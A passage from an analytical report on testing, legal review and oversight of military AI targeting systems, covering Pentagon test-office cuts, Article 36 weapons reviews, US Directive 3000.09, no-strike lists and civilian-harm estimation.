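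Wargames give weak evidence about error rates. Ten games without a serious failure suggest only that the failure rate is probably below about 26 percent, and players from one's own side may not think of what a real enemy would do. Wargames are mainly useful for finding failures that developers can then test for more often.

Kuntz proposes that selected commands, including those for Europe, the Indo-Pacific and special operations, develop their own AI and measuring tools in competition with a reorganized central AI office. After two to four years, the defense secretary would choose one set of tools for the whole department. Competition might produce better measures than a single office would. But commands hoping to keep their new budgets and powers would have a reason to prefer measures that made their systems look good, so someone without a stake in the result would have to check the scores.

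### Whether the Pentagon has common measures

In June 2025, Kuntz wrote that the Pentagon seemed to lack department-wide measures. She considered its official principles, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, far too general. But the Pentagon also had more specific guidance by then. Its operational test office issued a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, and a Responsible AI toolkit, released in 2023, helps project teams assess risks and choose tools for managing them.

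The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was also working on the problem. Its AI Quantified program looks for mathematical guarantees about what a model can do, which is close to what Kuntz means by predicting robustness. Another program, SABER, aims to build a red team to assess AI systems for the battlefield. Kuntz's claim is therefore too strong if she means that nobody was developing such tools. Her point about common measures is more convincing. Two programs can follow the same manual and both report 95 percent accuracy when one tested in an empty desert and the other in a crowded city, so a commander can't compare the numbers. A research program also doesn't help until its results reach the people planning operations.

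Three months earlier, Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) had called for a technically grounded testing framework across the armed forces, according to CNAS's *Sharper* (2025). More recent audits suggest that the armed forces will not have one soon. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's safeguards in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) writes the guidance on responsible AI, but the military services and agencies carry it out.

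GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that four respondents said no requirements for their system matched the department's Responsible AI principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs. Some programs therefore lack even the requirements that a common measure could build on, though ten selected cases can't show how common these gaps are among all 378.

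The office responsible for closing such gaps had filled three of its ten authorized Responsible AI positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. The Pentagon accepted GAO's two recommendations, to define how the council works and to address the staff shortage.

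Official policy now puts speed first. A January 2026 strategy set new timelines for AI development and directed the department to measure how new AI affects its missions. This is a kind of department-wide measure, but it may not reveal errors. A system that triples the number of targets found could score well on mission impact even if its share of wrong targets stayed the same. The strategy also defined Responsible AI as using models without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military applications, which the Pentagon also demanded of Anthropic.

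### Assurance cases and allied rules

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is good enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim, for example that a detector will flag fewer than one civilian vehicle in 1,000 in open country in summer. The developer breaks this into smaller claims, such as that the test images resemble the area, that the trials were independent, and that the tested version is the one in service. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step, which is difficult with a single accuracy score.

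Britain has long required similar safety cases for military equipment. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that covers a system's whole life and makes named senior officers responsible for it. Under NATO's principles, each AI application should have a well-defined use, and members should test its reliability within that use throughout its service. NATO's revised strategy of July 2024 also calls for shared testing arrangements. The principles are political commitments, and neither they nor JSP 936 sets a maximum error rate for identifying targets.

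A safety case can also be a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. Developers of military AI could make the same mistake if they write the safety case after their superiors have decided to use the system.

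### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

In the United States, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation provides an independent check on major weapons. The military services run their own tests, and the office reviews the test plans and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress. Congress created it in 1983 after failures such as the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, explains that an operational test examines whether a weapon would be useful in combat, not only whether it meets its technical specifications. For AI, this could mean a trial with real crews, bad weather and an opponent, rather than only a score on pictures held back from training.

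In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons delivery, and he put the savings at $300 million a year. The office had 126 authorized civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

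GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks down the authorized posts by area, but its figures for May 2025 add up to only 89, apparently because they leave out some posts.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
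| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The number of programs the office oversees also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some left the list because the Pentagon had canceled or merged them, so the cuts don't explain the whole decline. Even so, the number of programs per authorized civilian post rose from two or three to almost six, before falling to about four by January 2026. Staff told GAO they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made it more likely that troops would get weapons with undocumented shortcomings. GAO also found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes.

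The cuts affected access to test data as well as people. When work stopped on a support contract, the office's staff had trouble getting the data for about two months. Testers need such data because they predict accuracy in new conditions by reweighting test results. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own store of digital test data.

Fast-track programs may escape this oversight altogether. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 programs in one such track, the middle tier of acquisition, were on the office's list, according to a letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Staff worried that the services could use this track to avoid some tests. These figures cover all kinds of weapons and don't show how many AI systems went untested. But a policy of fielding AI quickly is likely to make fast tracks more attractive.

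The public can now see fewer of the results. By the end of July 2026 the office had removed all its annual reports from its website, and Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded their return, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). By May the office had also missed Congress's deadline for explaining how the reorganization affected testing, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

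### Moving fast or testing more

One argument for fielding military AI quickly is that test results can go out of date. If an enemy changes its tactics every three months and a full test takes nine, the results describe conditions that no longer exist. In Ukraine, a force that had waited for a complete test of remotely controlled attack drones would have learned little about the self-guiding ones that followed Russian jamming. Delay also harms people, because troops must keep fighting with whatever they have, and older methods of finding targets make mistakes too.

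Pentagon officials add that bureaucracy causes much of the delay. The CDAO describes its approach as "taking calculated risks" to deliver new technology step by step. In 2025 the department moved this office lower, under its research chief. Andrew Mapes, a senior official there, said the change had let the office move much more quickly (Federal News Network, *AI & Data Exchange 2026*, 2026). The pace is still rising. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the fall of 2026, and within two months an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

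But a calculated risk requires an estimate, and without a measured error rate, officials can't tell whether a new system is better than the one it replaces. A faster system may also protect the force that uses it while civilians near the targets bear much of the danger if it is wrong.

More testing doesn't have to delay a system's use. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers when it plans a purchase, test in repeated short rounds, listen to users throughout, and use digital twins, which are computer models updated with data from the real equipment. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had not acted on any of them, according to the letter from Warren and Norcross. ARI proposes requiring a standard "model card" before the government signs a contract. The card would list the tests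 performed, known failures and suitable uses.

Such a card could also limit where a system may operate at first. A detector with 3,000 error-free trials over open water could go into service there while testers continue to test it over ports and cities. The navy would get a useful tool early without treating success at sea as evidence about a crowded harbor. This approach would not suit a weapon that a force needs in a city at once, because commanders would have to choose between a system with little evidence of how it performs there and whatever they already use. Even a few dozen local trials could reveal an error rate too high to accept.

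## Legal reviews of weapons and decision aids

Tests can show how often a drone mistakes a truck for a tank, and a legal review determines whether the law allows a force to use a drone that makes this mistake. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances." The article dates from 1977, when a new weapon was usually a physical object that changed little after delivery. AI models change more often, and much of the software that now helps to choose targets may not count as a weapon.

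### How a review works

States, not manufacturers, have the duty to conduct legal reviews. Sari and Evans (2026) explain in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* that a company can design an armed drone with its own money without triggering a British review. Britain must review the drone if it decides to buy it, and British funding for the company's research may trigger a review earlier. A weapon that other armies have used for years still counts as new for a state buying it for the first time.

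Reviewers usually work through questions like these:

| Question | Typical evidence | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Does a treaty or customary rule ban this weapon? | Design and materials | Little, since no treaty bans AI weapons as such |
| Would it cause unnecessary suffering or severe environmental damage? | Medical data on wounds; studies of the warhead | Little, if the warhead is a familiar one |
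| Can its user aim it at a military objective and limit its effects? | Accuracy trials | Accuracy depends on what the software recognizes, and where |
| Can its user respect distinction, proportionality and precautions? | Manuals, training plans, draft rules of engagement | Software does part of the work that people used to do |

Reviewers consider how a force normally expects to use a weapon, not every way a soldier could misuse it. A rifle passes even though someone could fire it at civilians. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, notes that many lawyers read Article 36 this way. A drone that hunts vehicles might therefore pass if the force plans to use it in open desert but fail if the plan is to use it in cities.

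Each state chooses its own reviewers. Britain gives the task to military lawyers from its three services, while some other states have committees that include engineers and doctors. Reviewers can approve a weapon, reject it or attach conditions, which the force then writes into its rules of engagement or operating procedures. For example, they might approve the drone only for daylight use in open country. No outside body checks their work, and Article 36 doesn't require a state to publish the result. It also doesn't forbid a state to develop or keep a weapon that it could never lawfully use.

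### Which states conduct reviews

Article 36 binds all 175 parties to the Protocol, but most have no known procedure for applying it. In counts from the past decade, around 20 states had a formal procedure, and Kwik notes that few states are open about how theirs works. Some states may keep their reviews secret. States that buy weapons abroad may rely on the seller's review, although the seller may have different treaty obligations and expect to use the weapon in different places.

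The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I but has reviewed its weapons since 1974. Kwik sees growing agreement that customary law requires every state at least to ensure that its forces can use their weapons lawfully. Lawyers often consider this duty narrower than the one in Article 36 of the Protocol, so a state might meet it without reviewing a weapon at each stage of development.

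### What AI changes

A recognition model may be accurate in a village and poor in a forest, whereas a bullet has much the same effect in both. A single approval for all uses of a model would therefore give little assurance. Reviewers can limit their approval to the terrain, seasons and viewing angles that testers covered, but they cannot do this for conditions that no one thought to record.

Test data can also leave out what a legal reviewer needs to know. Suppose testers report that a system recognizes enemy soldiers with 98 percent accuracy. Attacking someone who is surrendering is illegal, so the reviewer needs to know whether the system would detect that a soldier has raised his hands. If the test images showed no surrendering soldiers, the accuracy figure doesn't measure this.

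Sari and Evans think it should be fairly easy for software to detect that civilians are present, but much harder to identify people whom a force may lawfully attack. They are probably too optimistic about the first task, since many fighters wear no uniform and a camera can't show whether someone belongs to an armed group. They also point out that lawyers have not agreed whether a high level of certainty means a score of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. Until a state chooses a figure, its testers don't know what result the system has to reach.

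It is not always clear when an update invalidates an earlier approval. Britain reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability, and Australia does so after modifications. The effects of retraining can be harder to identify than a new part in a missile, because retraining may change millions of weights slightly. Some lawyers fear that if a system keeps learning in the field, its review could become invalid as soon as a force uses it. Kwik considers this fear exaggerated, because adjusting individual weights does not fundamentally change how an algorithm behaves.

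That may be true of most small adjustments, but retraining can make a model worse at some tasks, as happened with the detector trained further on civilian drone images. A change in measured behavior would be a more useful trigger for a new review. For instance, a state could require one whenever an update causes more errors on ambulances, even if overall accuracy improves.

### Reviewing functions, and reviewing again

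The military lawyer Damian Copeland has proposed reviewing autonomous weapons by function. Reviewers list what the system does, identify which tasks the law regulates, and ask for evidence on each of those. If a drone flies to an area, classifies the vehicles there and decides when to fire, the flight raises few questions under the law of war. Classification affects distinction, so reviewers need results for civilian vehicles. The timing of the shot affects precautions, so they need to know whether the drone would break off if a bus arrived.

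This approach helps testers collect the evidence lawyers need, and an update to the navigation software would not require a new review of everything else. But errors add up from one function to the next, so reviewers also need results for the complete system.

Many states review a weapon more than once during its development. Britain holds its first review when the Ministry of Defence commits money to a project, a point known as "initial gate." The weapon hasn't been built yet, so changes are still cheap. Reviewers of a drone, for example, can ask for a way to recall it, but they can't yet judge how well it recognizes vehicles, because there is no finished model to test.

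Kwik argues that reviews would miss some errors even if they took place at every stage and after every change. In one hypothetical case, autonomous drones pass careful tests that include the clothing typical of a region. During a month-long operation there, they kill several civilians because a traditional pattern, seen from a particular angle, leads the software to misidentify the wearer. Most rules on repeat reviews would not apply, because neither the drones nor the region has changed, even though people now know about the fault.

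Kwik therefore wants states to treat every approval as provisional. They would keep collecting data after a system enters service and revise the approval as soon as they found a danger. In the drone case, reviewers might bar the drones from regions where people wear such patterns. In another hypothetical case, a language model gives worse advice on targets when officers phrase their questions urgently. Kwik thinks withdrawing approval would be reasonable there, since angry or enthusiastic phrasing may affect the advice too.

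Reviewers can do this only if someone puts the reports from different units together. If 20 platoons each see a drone misidentify one civilian, each commander may take it for an accident. An officer who receives all 20 reports can see that local civilians are at risk and restrict the drones at once while reviewers reassess them, which will probably take more than a month. Kwik suggests building systems that log every input and output, like an aircraft's flight recorder. Hathaway and Khan, whose research Kwik cites, found that US forces put too little effort into collecting data after strikes and mostly checked whether the strikes had achieved their military aim.

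Drug regulation offers a precedent for repeated review. Patients can report side effects to their doctors, but civilians under attack often have no way to report an error to the force that made it. Kwik accepts that repeated review can't prevent the first accident, needs many staff, and goes beyond what Article 36 requires. The proposal assumes that states act in good faith and have already done the usual testing. A state that skipped the testing could use "provisional" approval as an excuse to field a weapon and discover its faults through harm to civilians.

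### Whether decision aids need a review

Neither Maven nor Lavender fires a weapon, so Article 36 covers them only if they count as a means or method of warfare. Sari and Evans examine a hypothetical case from an ethics exercise by the British defense ministry's research laboratory. In it, a commander orders a strike recommended by a decision-support system, and flawed information about civilian movements leads to excessive civilian harm. They conclude that the system is neither a means nor a method of attack.

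On one view, means of warfare are weapons and the equipment they need to work as intended, which doesn't include software that advises a commander. A method of warfare is the way a force uses its weapons, such as aerial bombardment. On this view, software doesn't become a method by influencing a decision to attack. A slide presentation can also influence that decision, and nobody would call the computer that produced the slides a method of warfare.

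Sari and Evans would answer differently if the software sent its targets straight to the units that strike them. Choosing targets automatically could then reasonably count as a method of warfare. But it is unclear how much human involvement would keep it from counting as one. An officer who takes 20 seconds to confirm that a target is a man, as one described doing in Gaza, has made a decision, although the software did most of the selection. Sari and Evans describe the line between supporting human judgment and replacing it as fluid. If such a brief check is enough to avoid a legal review, the systems that operators check least will go unreviewed, along with those they check carefully.

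Kwik assumes that reviews should include decision aids. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes that software be treated as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. A false label can cause an unlawful attack whether it comes from a missile's computer or appears on an analyst's screen, so there is a good case for reviewing both. But commanders also rely on maps, weather forecasts and spreadsheets, which makes it difficult to decide which aids to review.

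Copeland's focus on functions could limit which software a state reviews. The state could review any software that identifies targets, estimates how many civilians are present or recommends weapons, but not software that forecasts the weather. It could adopt this as policy without deciding what the treaty's words mean.

The commander must verify the target in either case. Sari and Evans say that relying on software without good grounds for trusting it would be no better than flipping a coin. They accept that commanders may rely on the work of developers, testers and reviewers instead of testing the software themselves. Without a review, commanders have less to rely on, and they can hardly make up for its absence during a campaign.

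### What US Directive 3000.09 covers

The United States has an approval process for autonomous weapons in addition to its legal reviews. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before they enter service. The Pentagon's general counsel coordinates on their legal review.

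An approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environment or targets, or the enemy's expected countermeasures, change beyond what the original approval covered. This rule is broader than many on repeat reviews, because moving a weapon from a desert to a city could require new approval even if the software stayed the same. It probably wouldn't apply to Kwik's drones, because their fault was discovered without any such change.

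Several kinds of weapons don't need the senior officials' approval, though they still need testing. These include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only what an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption for supervised systems probably covers Patriot, even though its misidentifications in 2003 contributed to the deaths of three airmen. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit such waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also pointed out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

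Some weapons are hard to classify as semi-autonomous or autonomous. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group," such as a formation of tanks, instead of a single target. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a formation that scatters before a swarm of drones reaches it. If the drones then search for individual tanks, the software may be selecting the targets. The swarm could still have avoided senior review because the Pentagon had classified it as semi-autonomous.

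The directive covers only weapon systems, so it leaves out software that merely recommends targets to a person. On June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. He also ordered standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days. Just Security saw the update as a chance to clarify the rules for AI that advises people earlier in the targeting process. The deadline for the update was September 3, but there seem to be no public reports of a new version, so the 2023 text may still apply.

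Congress has been trying to close the same gap. The House committee's defense bill would have the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that supports target development, weapon selection and attack recommendations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Senate committee's version would write the directive's review process into law, require systems to record the data and logic behind target selection, and create a repository of failures and near misses, Liang reports. Reviewers could use such a repository to notice a pattern like the one in Kwik's drone example. In the summer of 2026, it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would pass.

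### From legal duties to contract requirements

Many AI companies now develop military products with private money and sell them ready-made, so a legal review may come only after most of the work is finished. If reviewers then find a serious problem, the British Ministry of Defence has to pay for a redesign, restrict the system's use or abandon it. Sari and Evans warn that the more urgently the forces need the system, the greater the pressure to interpret the law generously. They want the ministry to work out the legal requirements for each kind of system and explain them to companies before they start building.

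So far the ministry has published little such guidance. In JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, the section on law and ethics has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics but only three on law. The directive tells developers to get their own legal advice. Most British AI companies are small and don't employ experts in the law of war. Even a company with such experts can't decide how Britain interprets its obligations. The ministry's weapons reviewers try to advise their colleagues early, but they have no mandate to help companies that are new to defense.

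The system in Sari and Evans's hypothetical case neither showed how uncertain its information was nor explained its recommendations. They don't draft contract clauses, but their analysis suggests that some could require a system to do both.

| Legal duty | Possible contract requirement | Evidence before acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything feasible to verify the target | In open country in summer, flag at most 4 in 10,000 civilian vehicles and at least 70 percent of military ones | Trials on new images that the developer has not seen |
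| Consider other reasonably available information | Display the source and date of every record, and any that conflict | Trials with deliberately outdated and contradictory records |
| Refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm | Estimate the number of civilians as a range and leave the legal judgment to the commander | Comparison with scenes where testers know the true number |
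| Call off an attack that becomes unlawful | Let the operator stop the attack until 10 seconds before impact | Field trials, including jamming |
| Review the system again after changes | Log inputs and outputs, and notify the ministry of every update | Inspection of the logs by the ministry's own staff |

The first requirement sets limits for each kind of vehicle because a supplier can't promise a particular precision without knowing the local mix of vehicles, which the state has to estimate.

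The state must also decide how many errors are legally acceptable. Companies have been careful not to promise too much. Palantir, for example, accepts a responsibility to ensure that its products are "informed" by its customers' obligations under the law of war. Sari and Evans observe that this is not necessarily a promise that the products comply with that law. Even a system that meets every requirement can contribute to an unlawful attack if the commander ignores other intelligence.

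### Whether reviews are enough

In addition to national legal reviews, the ICRC wants bans on autonomous weapons that nobody can sufficiently understand or predict and on those that target people.

The ban on unpredictable weapons would partly repeat existing law, which already prohibits weapons that their users can't direct at a military objective. A state that reviewed its weapons honestly would reject the worst ones anyway. A new treaty could make more difference to weapons that are fairly but not entirely predictable, because each state now sets its own standard for them, usually in secret. But someone would still have to decide what counts as "sufficiently" predictable and measure whether a weapon meets that standard. Without inspections, the state that wants to use the weapon would again do both.

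The ban on targeting people would be easier to apply because a reviewer could check whether the weapon's list of targets includes people without needing to know its error rate. The ban would therefore cover even a weapon that distinguished fighters from civilians better than soldiers do. Kuntz opposes the bans for the sake of speed, but she would keep AI from identifying targets in firing networks until tools can predict its accuracy. For now, she and the ICRC would both rule out many unpredictable systems, though they would disagree more if the tools worked.

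The US government has long argued that existing law is adequate and has preferred non-binding commitments. In 2023 it launched a political declaration calling for steps such as legal reviews to ensure that military AI is used lawfully. Dozens of states have endorsed it. The declaration covers decision aids more clearly than Article 36 does, but states can ignore it without breaking the law. The White House has since ordered agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," while also requiring AI to be reliable and robust.

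UN talks on autonomous weapons have produced some agreement on reviews. In 2019 the participating states adopted a guiding principle that closely follows Article 36. In 2023 they agreed that states must not use autonomous weapons that are incapable of complying with the law of war, and that states should, when necessary, limit the targets, duration and area of an attack. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed by 159 votes to two that international law applies throughout the life of a military AI system. None of these texts specifies how predictable a weapon must be or requires states to publish their reviews.

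The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums use no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. The expert group leading the talks on these weapons works by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. It was due to report to a review conference in November 2026. Any treaty that states adopted there would still need ratification, and in December 2026 no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force. The talks don't cover software such as Maven when a person approves each strike, so any review of it is up to the state that uses it.

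## Checks made by the unit and during an attack

Legal reviewers can approve a model for use in open country in summer, but only the unit using it can check whether each operation matches those conditions. Before each strike, officers also compare the target with lists of protected sites, look at recent images and estimate how many civilians the attack would harm. Software now does some of these checks, sometimes with the same records used to identify the target.

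### What a unit should know about its software

Kuntz wants "qualitative tools" to accompany measurements of accuracy. These are descriptions and training that help soldiers judge whether an algorithm suits their operation, without requiring them to become AI experts. A description would give the algorithm's assumptions, for instance that only the enemy drives Russian tanks, the standard confidence level required for a positive identification, and any use of generative AI. Decision-support software would label each result with the algorithm that produced it.

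Users would study such a description when they first learn the system, and again before and after exercises. Kuntz doesn't expect anyone to read it while a missile is approaching. Some exercises would include a detail that makes an assumption false, such as an ally with Russian tanks. Afterwards, instructors would discuss what should have warned the unit. But developers can only list assumptions they know about. If a radar model recognizes vehicles partly by the ground around them, its developer would probably not have thought to mention that.

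Many experts would leave this evaluation to the Pentagon's testers, but Kuntz wants the fighting unit to do it regularly too. The unit is the first to notice that local conditions have changed. But it has few specialists, and a commander who needs targets has a reason to decide that the assumptions still hold. Kuntz would also like some units to collect new examples and retrain a model in the field. That might be the fastest way to correct drift, though the retrained model would be used in combat without most of the tests the earlier version had passed.

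In Kuntz's example of pupils visiting an isolated military base, an assumption stops being true. Suppose the base's vehicles are the targets, and the software's description assumes that no civilian vehicles are inside the fence. Three school buses then drive in. If the model wrongly flags 5 percent of civilian vehicles and its errors are independent, it has a 14 percent chance of flagging at least one bus (1 − 0.95³). A stricter confidence threshold that cuts the false-positive rate to 0.5 percent lowers that chance to 1.5 percent. The model's errors would probably not be independent for three identical buses in the same light, so it might flag all of them or none.

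No threshold protects pupils who get off the buses and stand near a real target, so the commander could also bar attacks on that part of the base or wait until the buses leave. Either would sacrifice little military advantage unless the base is about to launch something. Kuntz would let commanders adjust the threshold but doesn't explicitly say they may refuse to use the algorithm. That follows from her view that soldiers should judge whether they can use it responsibly.

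### Lists, images and a second source

US forces keep a No Strike List of civilian sites around the world, such as hospitals and schools. The list protects only the sites that someone has added to it, so an unlisted site may still be civilian. The law presumes that a school is civilian whether or not it is listed.

A correct entry on a no-strike list helps only if it reaches the people who fire. In October 2015 a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the No Strike List, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without loading the list into the aircraft's systems. They mistook the hospital for a building several hundred meters away.

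Recent images can show that a target's record is out of date, but only if someone compares the two. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes other outlets' reporting, says the imagery used for the Minab strike was seven years old. Images from 2019 should have shown the wall between the school and the naval base, so newer ones might not have helped a reviewer who wasn't looking for changes.

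In 2019, according to The Decoder, one analyst flagged the changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Officials reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, and the note never reached commanders. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late.

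Target vetting, a further check on whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, is optional under US doctrine. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it for strikes on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command did it for Minab. Vetting is most useful when it draws on a source that could contradict the target file, such as a phone directory or a school website.

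### Estimating the harm to civilians

If the target seems valid, planners estimate the harm to people and buildings around it. The US method, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff set it out in 2012, has five levels. Planners can stop once no civilian object remains inside the weapon's danger zone.

| Level | What planners ask |
|---|---|
| 1 | Is the target valid, and are there civilian objects within the widest danger zone of the available weapons? |
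| 2 | Would a guided weapon keep them outside the zone? |
| 3 | Would a particular warhead and fuze do so? |
| 4 | Would a different direction of attack, a delayed fuze or the surrounding walls protect them? |
| 5 | How many people would the attack probably kill or injure, by day and by night? |

In simplified form, the calculation at the last level adds up the following product for every building at risk:

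floor area in the danger zone × people per unit of area × share of them killed or injured

Suppose 600 square meters of an office building are in the zone. A table gives three people per 100 square meters during working hours, so planners expect 18 people inside. If a quarter of them would be killed or injured, the estimate is between four and five casualties. If the offices have since become a school with 120 people in that space, the same blast would kill or injure 30. The blast calculation may be right in both cases, but the casualty estimate also depends on an accurate record of what the building is used for.

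Misidentifying the target causes a larger error. If planners believe a school is part of a naval base, they will probably treat the people inside as military personnel and look for civilians only in neighboring buildings. An estimate of civilian casualties for Minab could therefore have been low even though the missile was about to hit more than a hundred children.

The 2012 method didn't account for weapons that malfunction, secondary explosions or civilians who pass by unexpectedly. A count of people near the blast also leaves out patients who die because an attack on a power plant cut off a hospital's electricity. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict suggests in Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help predict damage to essential infrastructure and better account for local building materials.

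An average can also hide differences that matter to a commander's decision. For example, one attack may be certain to harm ten civilians, while another has a 90 percent chance of harming nobody and a 10 percent chance of harming 100, because there may be a wedding next door. The expected harm is ten civilians in both cases, but in the second the commander can send a drone to check for a wedding.

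### Software that looks for civilians

At an AI exhibition in 2025, Palantir demonstrated a tool called the Collateral Concern Check. The user picks a distance from the proposed target and a set of databases, and the software finds every listed civilian site within that distance. It always searches the No Strike List. Because that list can be out of date, users can add other databases, such as phone locations or photographs gathered by aid groups. They can also decide how many such checks a target must pass.

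This makes it harder to forget a check, but a search finds only what the chosen databases contain. A school that is missing from all of them produces no warning. If the No Strike List and the target file both rely on the same old survey, the check will miss the survey's errors. Business listings would have been a better check at Minab than another military database, because they included the school. Letting users choose the settings is a weakness, since someone in a hurry can pick a small radius and a single list.

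A second Palantir application uses AI to detect civilians in video, images and documents, and the user confirms or rejects each detection. It can find people whom no building database would list. An operator who expects a command post may still reject a correct detection, so a force might require a second person to approve each rejection.

When software detects no civilians, that is weaker evidence of their absence than it seems. Suppose there is an even chance that a family is in a house, and the software detects 60 percent of families and never raises a false alarm. If it detects nothing, the chance that a family is there is still 29 percent. If people mostly stay indoors, so that the software detects only 10 percent of families, the chance is 47 percent, and the commander knows little more than before the check.

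AI can also search for outdated records. In a hypothetical list of 2,000 military sites, 190 have become civilian. A program that compares old and new images flags 80 percent of those 190 and 10 percent of the others, 333 sites in total. At half an hour each, analysts can examine these in about 167 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for the whole list. But 38 civilian sites remain among the 1,667 that the program didn't flag, and reviewers may look at these less carefully because they seem to have passed a check.

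David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, welcomes such tools but blames policy for much of the delay in past campaigns. Planners told him in 2015 that a target in Syria could take more than 45 days to approve. He also thinks the tools would be useless in a war with China, when there might be thousands of targets a day, many far from civilians. A Pentagon official, speaking anonymously to the magazine, replied that speed raises the risk to civilians and that Chinese jamming could divert weapons onto them. Deptula may be right that the tools would not help with a bunker or an invasion fleet, but a check that takes seconds would still make sense for a port or a rail yard in a city.

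### Whether proportionality can be a number

Many lawyers object to any formula for proportionality because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. A bridge may have great military value on the morning of an offensive and very little a week later. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Statman and colleagues asked military officers and academic experts to judge hypothetical attacks and found little agreement on how many civilian deaths would be excessive. Software that weighed civilian deaths against military advantage at a fixed rate would apply one of these disputed judgments, and its users might never notice.

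Officers may also treat a limit on civilian deaths as an allowance. Israel reportedly raised its limit for an attack on one senior Hamas operative from one civilian to 15, and Spink suggested that this increased civilian deaths. Under such a rule, an officer who receives an estimate of 12 civilian deaths may assume the attack is permitted without asking whether hitting this particular operative justifies them.

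But the treaty refers to "expected" harm, so an attacker needs some expectation, and a documented estimate is easier to challenge than a commander's hunch. Estimates also help with decisions that don't require weighing civilian harm against military advantage. If two weapons are equally likely to destroy a launcher, and one would harm two civilians and the other ten, the duty to take precautions favors the first. The decision is harder when the weapon that would harm fewer civilians is also less likely to destroy the launcher.

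Houston Cantwell, now a retired Air Force general, faced that kind of judgment in 2010. He was flying an F-16 over Afghanistan when an army convoy came under fire from buildings in a town. Bombing the buildings would have been lawful, he says, but would probably have destroyed nearby houses. He could see the fire was doing little damage, and he held back. A gunship with more suitable weapons arrived 15 minutes later. An estimate of civilian casualties would have helped him, but he also had to judge how much danger the convoy was in and whether it could wait.

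A ceiling on expected civilian deaths can leave room for judgment if it only determines who decides. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, attacks expected to kill more than 30 civilians needed the defense secretary's approval. Whether an estimate was above or below that threshold didn't settle whether the attack was lawful.

### Rules of war written into software

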